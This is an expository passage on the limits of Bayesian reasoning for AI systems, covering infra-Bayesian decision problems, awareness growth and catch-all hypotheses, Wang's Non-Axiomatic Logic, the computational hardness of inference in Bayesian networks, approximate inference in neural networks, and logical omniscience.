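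The method fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take that box alone. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so nothing proves the prediction wrong, and this bad case remains in the set. Kosoy and Appel call the condition that excludes such problems pseudocausality. If the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake, every prediction may be tested, and the method works again.

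Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the open box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The two are equal when α is 0.55. The agent took one box above that value and both boxes below it, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test checks its calculation and not its ability to learn. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends one box here.

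The two theories lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent a million dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 499,950 dollars on average. After the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses, because paying would just lose it 100 dollars. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the tails branch in its offset, so it pays. Whether paying is rational is controversial, since the agent already knows it won't receive the million dollars.

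### Choosing the sets

The most common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that it is too pessimistic. Its defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, and averages over everything else with a prior. But someone has to decide which uncertainties to treat in which way. In the trap bandit, Aryal and colleagues could have given the safe and risky worlds prior weights, which would have made their agent an ordinary Bayesian. They treated this uncertainty as Knightian instead, so the agent avoided the better arm even when 99% of worlds were safe.

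The edges of a set also matter, because the worst case lies on them. In the interval bandit, the agent chose the second arm because its lowest possible chance was 0.4, against 0.3 for the first. If the designers had set that lower limit to 0.29, the agent would have pulled the first arm forever, even though the middle of the second arm's range would still have been higher. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would not have changed its choice. Infra-Bayesianism removes the need to pick one distribution from the set, but the decision can depend just as heavily on where the designers draw the set's boundary.

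Critics also doubt that useful partial hypotheses are much easier to find than complete ones. A model such as "this corridor is passable at least 70% of the time" is false if the building ever closes for a week, since Appel and Kosoy require a true model to hold after every possible history. Designers could add the exceptions one by one, but each would make the model more detailed. They could instead widen the set until it covers every exception, but the model's guarantee might then be worthless.

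Gelb describes a partial answer in which an agent merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones and uses sets of probabilities for the transitions between them. For example, a robot could treat every arrangement of people in a lobby as the single state "crowded". It would still have a guarantee for the full environment without modeling how the people move. The sets must be wide enough to cover what happens inside the merged states and narrow enough to support a useful plan. If no set in the class contains the truth, the regret bounds no longer apply. Infra-Bayesian updating, like Bayes' rule, has no step for adding a hypothesis.

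## Hypotheses nobody has thought of yet

Suppose an AI system has to find out why a website is slow. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to a database fault, 0.3 to a network fault and 0.2 to a memory shortage. Bayes' rule can help it decide among these three, but the real cause is an outside program copying every page of the site, a possibility the system has never considered. Philosophers call this kind of gap unawareness, and the process of filling it awareness growth.

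Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list, so no observation can add the copying program. Listing the program with a probability of zero would not help, because the rule would leave it at zero. A universal prior would include the program from the start, but no computer can calculate with one.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways a list of possibilities can grow. Suppose someone going to the cinema expects either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If they realise the film could also be a drama, the list expands, because it was incomplete. If they realise the language could be easy or hard to follow, the list is refined, because each old possibility splits in two.

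### "Something else"

A simple way to complete any list of hypotheses is to add "something else." Abner Shimony discussed this in 1970 and called the extra item the catch-all hypothesis. If the system gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and an engineer later suggests the copying program, the system can give the new hypothesis part of that 0.1.

Critics ask where the 0.1 comes from. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest basing it on how often the agent's earlier lists proved incomplete. If one in ten past faults had an unlisted cause, the system would start with 0.1. Kyle Stanford's work on the history of science suggests the number should often be larger. He argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time and were later accepted.

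The likelihood is harder to set. Suppose the site turns out to be slow only at night, and each of the three listed causes gives this a probability of 0.01. The probability of this observation under "something else" is an average over all the unlisted causes, weighted by how plausible each one is. The system can't calculate that average without knowing what the causes are. If it guesses 0.001, the posterior probability of "something else" is about 1%. If it guesses 0.5, the posterior is about 85%.

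Wesley Salmon proposed comparing only the named hypotheses, because the odds between any two of them don't depend on the catch-all. In this example, the database is still more likely than the network to be the cause. But the system can't decide from those odds alone whether to repair the database or keep looking for other causes.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all, "none of the above", is well defined for the agent. It seems to presuppose a complete set of possibilities, which an agent with limited awareness can't survey. They concede that people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely, but deny that rationality clearly requires everyone to have a catch-all.

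De Canson (2020) defends the catch-all hypothesis in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*. She argues that an agent should never be completely certain about what it hasn't observed, so it needs a catch-all even if it never thinks of anything new. She also argues that a prior for the catch-all is no harder to justify than a prior for anything else unobserved. On her view, orthodox Bayesianism can treat every discovery as a finer division of possibilities the agent already had. She develops this view further in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*.

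This answers the complaint about the prior well, but it doesn't supply a likelihood. Designers could choose a fixed value. If they set it at 0.1, the night-time slowdown would raise the probability of "something else" from 10% to 53%, which could prompt the system to search for more causes. The chosen likelihood would then control how easily a search is triggered, and there would be little reason to bet on the resulting probability.

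### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that needs no catch-all. When an agent discovers a new possibility, it reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, which keeps their ratios unchanged. If the copying program gets 0.1, the three old causes share the other 0.9, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If the system later rules out the copying program, Bayes' rule divides these three numbers by 0.9 and restores the original probabilities, so the discovery is like an ordinary update run backwards.

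A refinement doesn't change the old probabilities. Someone who gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, and then realises that such weather could be humid or dry, divides the 0.2 between the two.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the rule to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent anticipate discoveries by assigning a probability to encountering consequences it can't yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences. An agent that expects such surprises to be bad would have a reason to avoid unfamiliar actions.

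### When the discovery is itself informative

Once the system thinks of the copying program, which uses memory, a memory shortage may seem more likely relative to a network fault, although the system has observed nothing new. Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails in cases like this. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, and an affair becomes less probable relative to a warm friendship.

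One reply is that in such cases the list first grows while the ratios stay the same, and then the person learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. Another reply is that "they are having an affair" means something different once the person has thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply. But if every discovery changed the meaning of the old statements, the rule would never apply to anything.

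A Bayesian could also reconsider the old evidence. Suppose the person originally gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95, and thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if there was an affair and 0.01 if there wasn't. After the visit, the probability of an affair is about 72%. The possibility of a party gives friends a reason for secrecy. If that raises the probability of a secret visit between friends from 0.01 to 0.05, the same calculation gives about 34%. This explains the change, but the agent has to keep its original priors and all its evidence, and reassess how well each old hypothesis explains that evidence.

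Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping the old ratio between two possibilities only when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two examples that cause trouble even for a restricted rule of this kind. In the first, a guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of. It then occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. They then discover that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives plausible numbers for both cases:

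| Case | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord: 0.5 → 0.4 | Bob: 0.5 → 0.4 | Other tenant: 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads: 0.5 → 0.5 | Lion: 0.5 → 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

The old probabilities are the same in both cases, but their ratio should stay fixed only in the guest case. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so under the restricted rule the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them, and they stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4, and the person believes that a fair coin favours tails. No rule based only on the old probabilities and the size of the new one can give the right answer in both cases.

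Mahtani argues that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. If these attitudes are probabilities the person had all along, ordinary conditioning can explain many changes of mind. De Canson objects that this view links beliefs so closely to dispositions that unawareness becomes impossible.

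A program with an explicit list of hypotheses has no such background attitudes unless its designers supply them. If they gave it a model in which the toss is fair whatever the engraving, for example, it would divide the probability of tails and leave the probability of heads unchanged.

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) draws a different lesson from Mahtani's examples. It argues that a theory must explain how the set of possibilities changes before specifying how to extend probabilities to the new set. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (Pettigrew, 2022) said that philosophers who study degrees of belief had no satisfactory account of awareness growth.

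The problem also affects commitments. The infra-Bayesian agent with the painted coin did well because it kept to its original plan. But *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that an AI system might commit to a plan and then discover a consideration that would have led it to choose a different one. For example, a system that had never conceived of another party's idea of fairness could make a catastrophic commitment when bargaining with that party.

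### What a prior takes for granted

In *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004), the computer scientist Pei Wang makes the broader criticism that Bayes' rule can't revise the background knowledge that went into the prior. Wang blames a confusion between two kinds of condition. The explicit condition in P(A | E) is E, the statement on which the reasoner updates. The implicit condition is whatever someone knew or assumed when choosing the prior.

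Wang's *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) explains why background knowledge and the statements a reasoner updates on aren't interchangeable. A reasoner can update only on a statement that is either true or false, is already among the statements it considers, and has a probability above zero. Background knowledge doesn't have to meet these requirements. Designers who know that a bird called Tweety can't fly can take this into account when choosing a prior for "birds can fly", but if the system has no statements about Tweety, it can't update on that fact later.

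The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended Bayes' rule to allow evidence that isn't certain. The reasoner replaces its old probability for a statement with a new one and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. Suppose a robot has seen a route succeed in 900 of 1,000 deliveries, and then another robot reports a probability of 0.5, based on one success in two attempts. If the first robot adopts that number, it discards what it learned from 1,000 deliveries. It should hardly change its estimate, but it can't tell that without knowing how much evidence each number is based on. A probability of 0.5 can mean plentiful, balanced evidence or no evidence at all. Wang (2011) concludes that each belief in a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers.

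Bayesians have answers to this part of the argument. Peter Cheeseman had claimed that a standard deviation can show how far a belief is likely to change. Wang objects that if every test gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero however many tests there are. This is true, but the posterior for the success rate still narrows as tests accumulate. With a uniform prior, its standard deviation falls from 0.077 after ten successes in ten tests to 0.010 after a hundred in a hundred. A robot that stores the whole posterior has the information Wang says is missing, and can combine the two delivery records by adding their counts.

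Bayesians can also treat an uncertain report as evidence of a given strength. If a claim has a probability of 0.9 and the report is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability falls to 0.75. Wang groups this method with Jeffrey's, although the original probability still affects the result.

Judea Pearl proposed measuring confidence in a probability by how little it would vary across the circumstances the reasoner might learn about. Wang replies that the reasoner must already have listed those circumstances, so the measure can't reflect ignorance about the background assumptions. For example, if a system's designers assumed that deliveries succeed or fail independently, no number of deliveries can change that assumption unless the system's hypotheses include an alternative to it.

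### Two numbers for each belief

Wang's alternative, Non-Axiomatic Logic, gives each statement a frequency and a confidence. If w cases bear on a statement and w₊ of them support it, then

frequency = w₊ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a positive constant. It sets how many future cases to compare with the evidence so far. With k = 1 and three favourable cases out of four, one more case can move the frequency from 0.75 only to 0.60 or 0.80.

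Suppose one source found that a route was clear on 3 of 4 trips, and another found it clear on 1 of 4 different trips. With k = 1, the system combines them as follows:

1. The first source gives a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.80.
2. The second gives a frequency of 0.25 and the same confidence.
3. The system recovers the amount of evidence from each confidence c, using w = k × c / (1 − c). Both amounts are 4.
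4. It averages the frequencies, weighted by these amounts, to get 0.50. The total evidence is 8, so the confidence is 8/9, or 0.89.

The second source therefore lowers the frequency from 0.75 to 0.50 but raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.89. The order of the reports makes no difference. If the reports might share any trips, the system keeps the one with higher confidence to avoid counting evidence twice.

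The system can choose between competing answers by ranking them by an expectation, c × (f − ½) + ½, where f is the frequency. With k = 1, this equals (w₊ + ½) / (w + 1), the Bayesian forecast for a coin in the first section. So for simple counts, the logic gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a particular prior.

The two approaches differ more when the system forms new statements. In Wang's 1993 example, which uses k = 2, a user says that about 90% of doves fly and that doves are birds. The system infers that 90% of birds fly, with a confidence of only 0.29. Similar information about swans raises the confidence to 0.45. The user then says that penguins are birds and don't fly, which lowers the frequency to 0.60 and raises the confidence to 0.55. The system didn't need a prior for penguins, or even the word, before the user mentioned them. Its statements don't have to share a total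 probability of 1, so it can add a new statement without lowering the values of the others.

One drawback of this freedom is that the system gives doves, swans and penguins equal weight, however many of each there are. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) notes that the frequency formula for such inferences differs drastically from anything in Bayesian statistics. Another drawback is that Wang's logic allows inconsistent beliefs. If a system gave three mutually exclusive causes an expectation of 0.5 each and used these numbers as betting prices, someone could make a Dutch book against it, a set of bets guaranteed to lose it money.

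High confidence means only that new evidence will change a belief less. It doesn't mean that the belief is accurate, as *Artificial General Intelligence*, Temple University's teaching notes on the logic, points out. After 1,000 tosses of a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, the statement "this coin lands heads" has a frequency of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.999. The system would predict the next toss well only if it also formed a statement about what follows heads and what follows tails.

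Patrick Hammer and colleagues described working programs based on the logic, versions of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), in 2016 and 2020. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning problems translated from ordinary language into a form that the newer version can run. The benchmark includes a problem only if the program's answer matches the known correct one. This makes it a useful test of translation, but it can't show how often NARS reasons correctly, because it leaves out the problems the program got wrong.

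Basic parts of the theory are still changing, and *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes a new account of how the logic should handle goals. NARS can combine familiar terms into statements that nobody gave it, such as the one about birds, but in Wang's example the user had to introduce penguins. To suspect the copying program, a system like NARS would need to already have the relevant concepts or get them from another source, such as a language model that writes new hypotheses on demand.

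## The cost of computing a posterior

Even if a language model supplied every missing hypothesis, the system would still have to compute the posterior. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all the hypotheses, and each additional yes-or-no question the system is unsure about can double the number of terms.

### A billion numbers for thirty questions

Suppose a fault-diagnosis system tracks 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a disk is full. A complete prior assigns a probability to each of their 2³⁰ possible combinations. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the last follows from the others, which leaves 1,073,741,823 to specify. Mukund (2023) notes in a lecture that treating all the variables as independent would take only 30 numbers. But then learning that the disk is full would reveal nothing about why the website is slow.

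A Bayesian network is a compromise between the two. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and no loops. The variables with arrows pointing to a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete combination. If no variable has more than three parents, no table needs more than eight numbers, so 240 numbers are enough for all 30 variables.

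Some questions take a lot of computation to answer even when the network has a short description. To find the probability that the disk is full given that the site is slow, the system must add up the probabilities of every combination in which both are true, and there are about 268 million of them. If the network is a simple chain, the system can sum over one variable at a time and finish in about 30 small steps. In general, the computation this method needs depends on the network's treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables the system has to consider together. A network of 1,000 variables needs tables of only 64 entries if its treewidth is 5, but a single table can have more than two quadrillion entries if its treewidth is 50.

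### A logic puzzle inside a network

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

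Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes*, show how to turn any formula into a network:

1. For each variable in the formula, add a network variable that is true with probability 1/2.
2. For each "and", "or" and "not", add a variable whose parents are the inputs to that operator. Its table copies the operator's truth table, so every entry is 0 or 1.
3. Compute the probability that the variable for the whole formula is true.

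Their example is the formula "neither x₁ nor x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy it, so the network gives it a probability of 5/8. For any formula with n variables, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast method for exact inference would solve satisfiability. It would also count the solutions, which computer scientists believe is much harder than deciding whether any exist.

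### Why an approximate answer can be as hard

Approximation is easy when there is no evidence to take into account. The system simulates the network by choosing a random value for each variable, given the values already chosen for its parents, and counts how often the event of interest occurs. About 10,000 simulations are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

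Once there is evidence, the system has to throw away the simulations that disagree with it. If the evidence consists of 30 independent observations that each had an even chance, only about one simulation in a billion survives, so the system needs about ten trillion to keep 10,000. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* lists this method as efficient only when the evidence was fairly probable beforehand. Any particular long log file was extremely improbable beforehand, so the method is inefficient for an AI system that has read one.

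Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior probability in a Bayesian network with a guaranteed error below 0.5 is NP-hard, even with one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable. An error of at most 0.5 can be guaranteed by always answering 0.5. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error efficiently for every network.

Even a very crude estimator, with an error always below 0.5, could solve satisfiability. In the network for a formula, the procedure estimates the probability that x₁ is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability can't be zero, so some solution has x₁ true. If the estimate is below 0.5, some solution has x₁ false. The procedure puts that value into the formula and repeats the step for each remaining variable. If the formula has any solution, this finds one, and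 checking it is quick. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that a fast randomised estimator can't exist either, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

The construction relies on probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby state that their hardness result is for networks whose conditional probabilities may come arbitrarily close to 0, and they give a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. But Kwisthout points out that Dagum and Luby's algorithm also needs the number of observed variables to be small. With many observations, approximation is hard even without extreme probabilities.

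Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian often say that it approximates the calculations it can't do exactly. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating a calculation doesn't guarantee that it becomes tractable. For example, finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses with the highest posterior probability, is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest.

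This may surprise modellers, whose algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms succeed on a restricted range of inputs, such as networks with small treewidth, while the theory is meant to cover all inputs. They advise modellers to state the restriction and prove that it makes the problem tractable. That is reasonable for a theory of vision or a medical diagnosis program, but it is harder for designers of an open-ended system, because they don't know which variables the system will need to connect.

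### What the proofs of 2026 changed

These hardness results matter only if some problems in NP have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this and write it as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. AI systems have recently settled several related questions, so the assumption needs checking.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of papers had relied. The hypothesis held that solving satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, even when each condition in the formula has only three. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions exactly in subexponential time. If the exponent grew like the square root of the number of variables, for example, a formula with 900 variables would take about 2³⁰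 steps instead of 2⁹⁰⁰. Inference in the networks built from such formulas amounts to counting solutions, so it also takes subexponential time. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both algorithms are theoretical and that Anthropic's paper makes no claim about solving formulas in practice.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes support from one result about Bayesian networks. Kwisthout writes that small treewidth is both necessary and sufficient for fast exact inference, but the 2010 proof that it is necessary assumed the hypothesis, so that part of the claim now needs another proof. Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's 1993 theorem do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold.

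On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't imply P ≠ NP, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* describes P versus NP as still open. Recent progress has therefore weakened the case that hard inference problems take exponential time, but not the case that they lack a fast general method.

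### Random walks and simpler shapes

Most Bayesians use one of two kinds of approximation. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the hypotheses. In its simplest form, it proposes a small change to the current hypothesis and always accepts the change if the new hypothesis is more probable. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's posterior probability divided by the current one's. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels out of this ratio, so MCMC doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the walk visits each region of hypotheses in proportion to its posterior probability.

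A walk through the hypotheses may take too long to approximate the posterior well. Suppose two very different explanations are equally probable, and every hypothesis between them is a million times less probable. A walk that takes small steps will probably stay near the explanation where it started, and the system will conclude that this explanation is almost certain. Bruinsma and colleagues note that it is very difficult to tell whether a walk has run for long enough, so practitioners rely on rules of thumb.

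Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family, where closeness is usually measured by KL divergence. The family often treats the parameters as independent, which makes the result overconfident. For example, if two parameters have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.95, the closest independent distribution gives each parameter a standard deviation only 31% of the correct one, so an interval that should contain 95% of the parameter's posterior probability contains 46%.

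A third method, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve centred on the posterior's peak. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Pierre Alquier described a model where the variational approximation converges to the truth as data accumulate but the Laplace approximation doesn't.

All three methods weaken the philosophical case for Bayesian reasoning. The Dutch book argument, for instance, applies to agents whose probabilities obey the axioms and who update exactly. Bruinsma and colleagues, who use Bayesian methods themselves, call such justifications "practically meaningless because our inference is approximate" and recommend testing each approximation on problems with a known answer.

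### Neural networks as a test

An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over all the weights and averages the predictions of many possible networks. Even a small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights, so researchers can only approximate this posterior.

In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that their sampled posteriors predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when they made the posterior "colder" by raising it to a power above 1 and rescaling it to sum to 1. A power of 4, for example, turns odds of 4 to 1 into 256 to 1. This made the posterior more confident than Bayes' rule allows, the opposite of what SafeBayes does. Bruinsma and colleagues report that one suggested cause, from the same experiments, is the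 bell-shaped prior that researchers usually put on the weights.

A year later Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior much more thoroughly, using 512 specialised processors, and found little sign of the effect. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, which the likelihood doesn't take into account. Their Bayesian networks also predicted better than both ordinarily trained networks and deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the forecasts of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. It needs no prior or posterior, and it takes only as much computing as training those few networks. Its forecasts were closer to those from the thorough sampling than the forecasts of standard variational inference were.

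The same sampled networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, often worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. Izmailov and colleagues explained why in a second 2021 paper. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior. The sampled networks therefore have random weights for that pixel, which do no harm until noise makes it bright. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these unused weights to zero. Exact Bayesian updating would have the same fault as the sampled networks, because the data contain no information about those weights. A better approximation to the posterior can therefore make predictions worse when the prior is poor, and Izmailov and colleagues proposed different priors to fix this.

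Fortuin and colleagues, who edited the report of a November 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, write that Bayesian deep learning often underdelivers in practice. They blame the difficulty of approximating posteriors, a shortage of flexible priors and a lack of suitable benchmarks. In a debate at the seminar over whether Bayes' theorem is broken for predictions with large models, one side argued that nobody has a clearly defined prior over the weights of a neural network. The other side blamed the implementations and pointed to the value of Bayesian methods for adapting a large model to a small dataset.

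Laurence Aitchison argued at the seminar that the initial training of a large model may not need an explicit posterior. If each training example appears only once, the model always predicts an example before learning from it, so overfitting is not a concern. Aitchison claimed that the standard training objective is then equivalent to Bayesian averaging. The argument fails when training repeats the data, and it leaves fine-tuning as the more natural place for Bayesian methods.

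The participants thought the most distinctive benefit of Bayesian methods was that they can update a model on new data without retraining it completely. Exact updating allows this, but approximate updating can fail to, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to learn while it works. Each approximate update starts from the last approximation, so errors accumulate, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the model eventually forgets old data. In 2025 experiments by Pituk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), approximate Bayesian neural networks failed tests of sequential updating.

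Papamarkou and colleagues, many of whom work on Bayesian deep learning, acknowledge that Bayesian methods have produced no major breakthrough in training language models. They think computing a full posterior over a language model's weights would take too much computation to be practical, and would rather use Bayesian reasoning in the much smaller layer that decides which model or tool to call.

### An ideal that nobody can reach

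Many defenders accept all of this and still treat exact Bayesian reasoning as the standard for real reasoners. Richard Ngo disputes this in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). Ngo imagines a machine with an enormous table that lists the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. It would act like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would reveal little about intelligence, because it only looks things up. Ngo considers an ideal Bayesian with a universal prior similar, because it simulates every possible universe, which is a different kind of operation from thinking.

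Ngo also argues that imitating an ideal Bayesian can be a mistake. An ideal Bayesian considers every far-fetched hypothesis. It never needs to reconsider old evidence, because it worked out all the consequences at once. It gains nothing by making predictions before seeing the data, whereas people do this to avoid explaining everything in hindsight. Someone with limited time should do the opposite in each case, and comparison with the ideal doesn't show why. The useful habits that people call Bayesian, such as starting from base rates, can be justified without appealing to the ideal.

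One reply to Ngo compares the ideal with the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Writing its equations on a car doesn't save any fuel, but a good engine designer knows them. Another commenter describes a company's spelling checker whose code multiplied a prior by the strength of the evidence, though nobody there still knew that it did. Because the commenter recognised this pattern, they became suspicious of two fitted exponents that should have been equal, and discovered that the test data had leaked into the training data.

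The spelling checker is a good example of Bayesian theory helping a programmer, but it had only a few, well-defined variables, and Ngo doesn't object to Bayesian statistics in such cases. The Carnot comparison is weaker than it looks. An engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures and measure how far the engine falls short, but nobody can measure how far a reasoner falls short of Solomonoff's predictor, because the predictor's forecasts are incomputable.

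Another defence includes the time spent computing in the expected-utility calculation. A delivery robot, for example, should spend another minute planning its route if the expected saving is worth more than the minute. But estimating the saving also takes time, as does deciding whether to estimate it, and so on without end. Designers can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as ten seconds of planning before each trip, which they can choose by testing several rules on past deliveries. Researchers who study resource-rational agents similarly look for the strategy that works best within a given machine's limits. The best strategy depends on which tasks the machine will face, which is what designers of open-ended systems know least about.

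Philosophers disagree about whether such limits belong in a theory of rationality. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild describes a dispute between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr objects that theories of bounded rationality excuse some limitations, such as a small memory, but not others, such as a tendency to misread statistics, and that only convention separates the two. Thorstad answers that the limitations that count are the fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture. Lopez-Wild objects that the ideal makes every human irrational, so it can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who consults tea leaves.

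Lopez-Wild proposes a middle way, which requires only that some computer program could calculate the agent's probabilities, with no limit on time or memory. On this view, a norm that no program can satisfy doesn't bind real agents. One result is that, on a wide class of spaces, any probability measure that a program can compute must be countably additive. This affects the earlier dispute about Bayesians who are certain of their own success, because the proposed way for them to doubt it was to give up countable additivity. If Lopez-Wild is right, an agent that runs on a computer can't do that on these spaces.

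The proposal keeps the generality of the ideal, but it doesn't reduce the computation that inference requires. Given enough time, a program can compute the posterior in every network that Cooper's theorem covers, so all these problems count as feasible by Lopez-Wild's standard. But a real system has to act before the calculation finishes. If it keeps calculating afterwards, its probabilities may change even though it has observed nothing new. Bayes' rule doesn't cover such changes, because it revises beliefs only in response to evidence.

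## Uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts

Probability theory requires a reasoner to have drawn every logical conclusion from the start, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The reasoner's beliefs therefore can't change through calculation alone. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since this is a fact of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must assign probability zero to the claim that it is. In neither case can the reasoner assign a probability of 10%, even before anyone has done the calculation.

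The betting argument for the probability axioms has the same consequence. An agent might pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent was certain to lose, and the bookmaker needed only to know a logical fact that the agent didn't to guarantee a profit. Some philosophers accept logical omniscience as part of an ideal of rationality, but that ideal gives no guidance to a system that has to predict a program's output before there is time to run the program.

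### Evidence that everyone already had

Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* gives the standard Bayesian definition of support: evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour objected that, by this definition, evidence a reasoner already knows can't confirm anything, because if P(E) is 1, then P(T | E) equals P(T). But astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains the difference, physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory.

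In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber argued that the new information is the discovery that the theory implies the old evidence. Suppose a physicist thinks general relativity has a 10% chance of being true. They also think there is a 90% chance that it implies the known shift in Mercury's orbit if the theory is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. When they learn that it does, the theory's probability rises to 25%. This calculation works only for someone who was unsure what the theory implied, so it requires giving up the assumption of logical omniscience.

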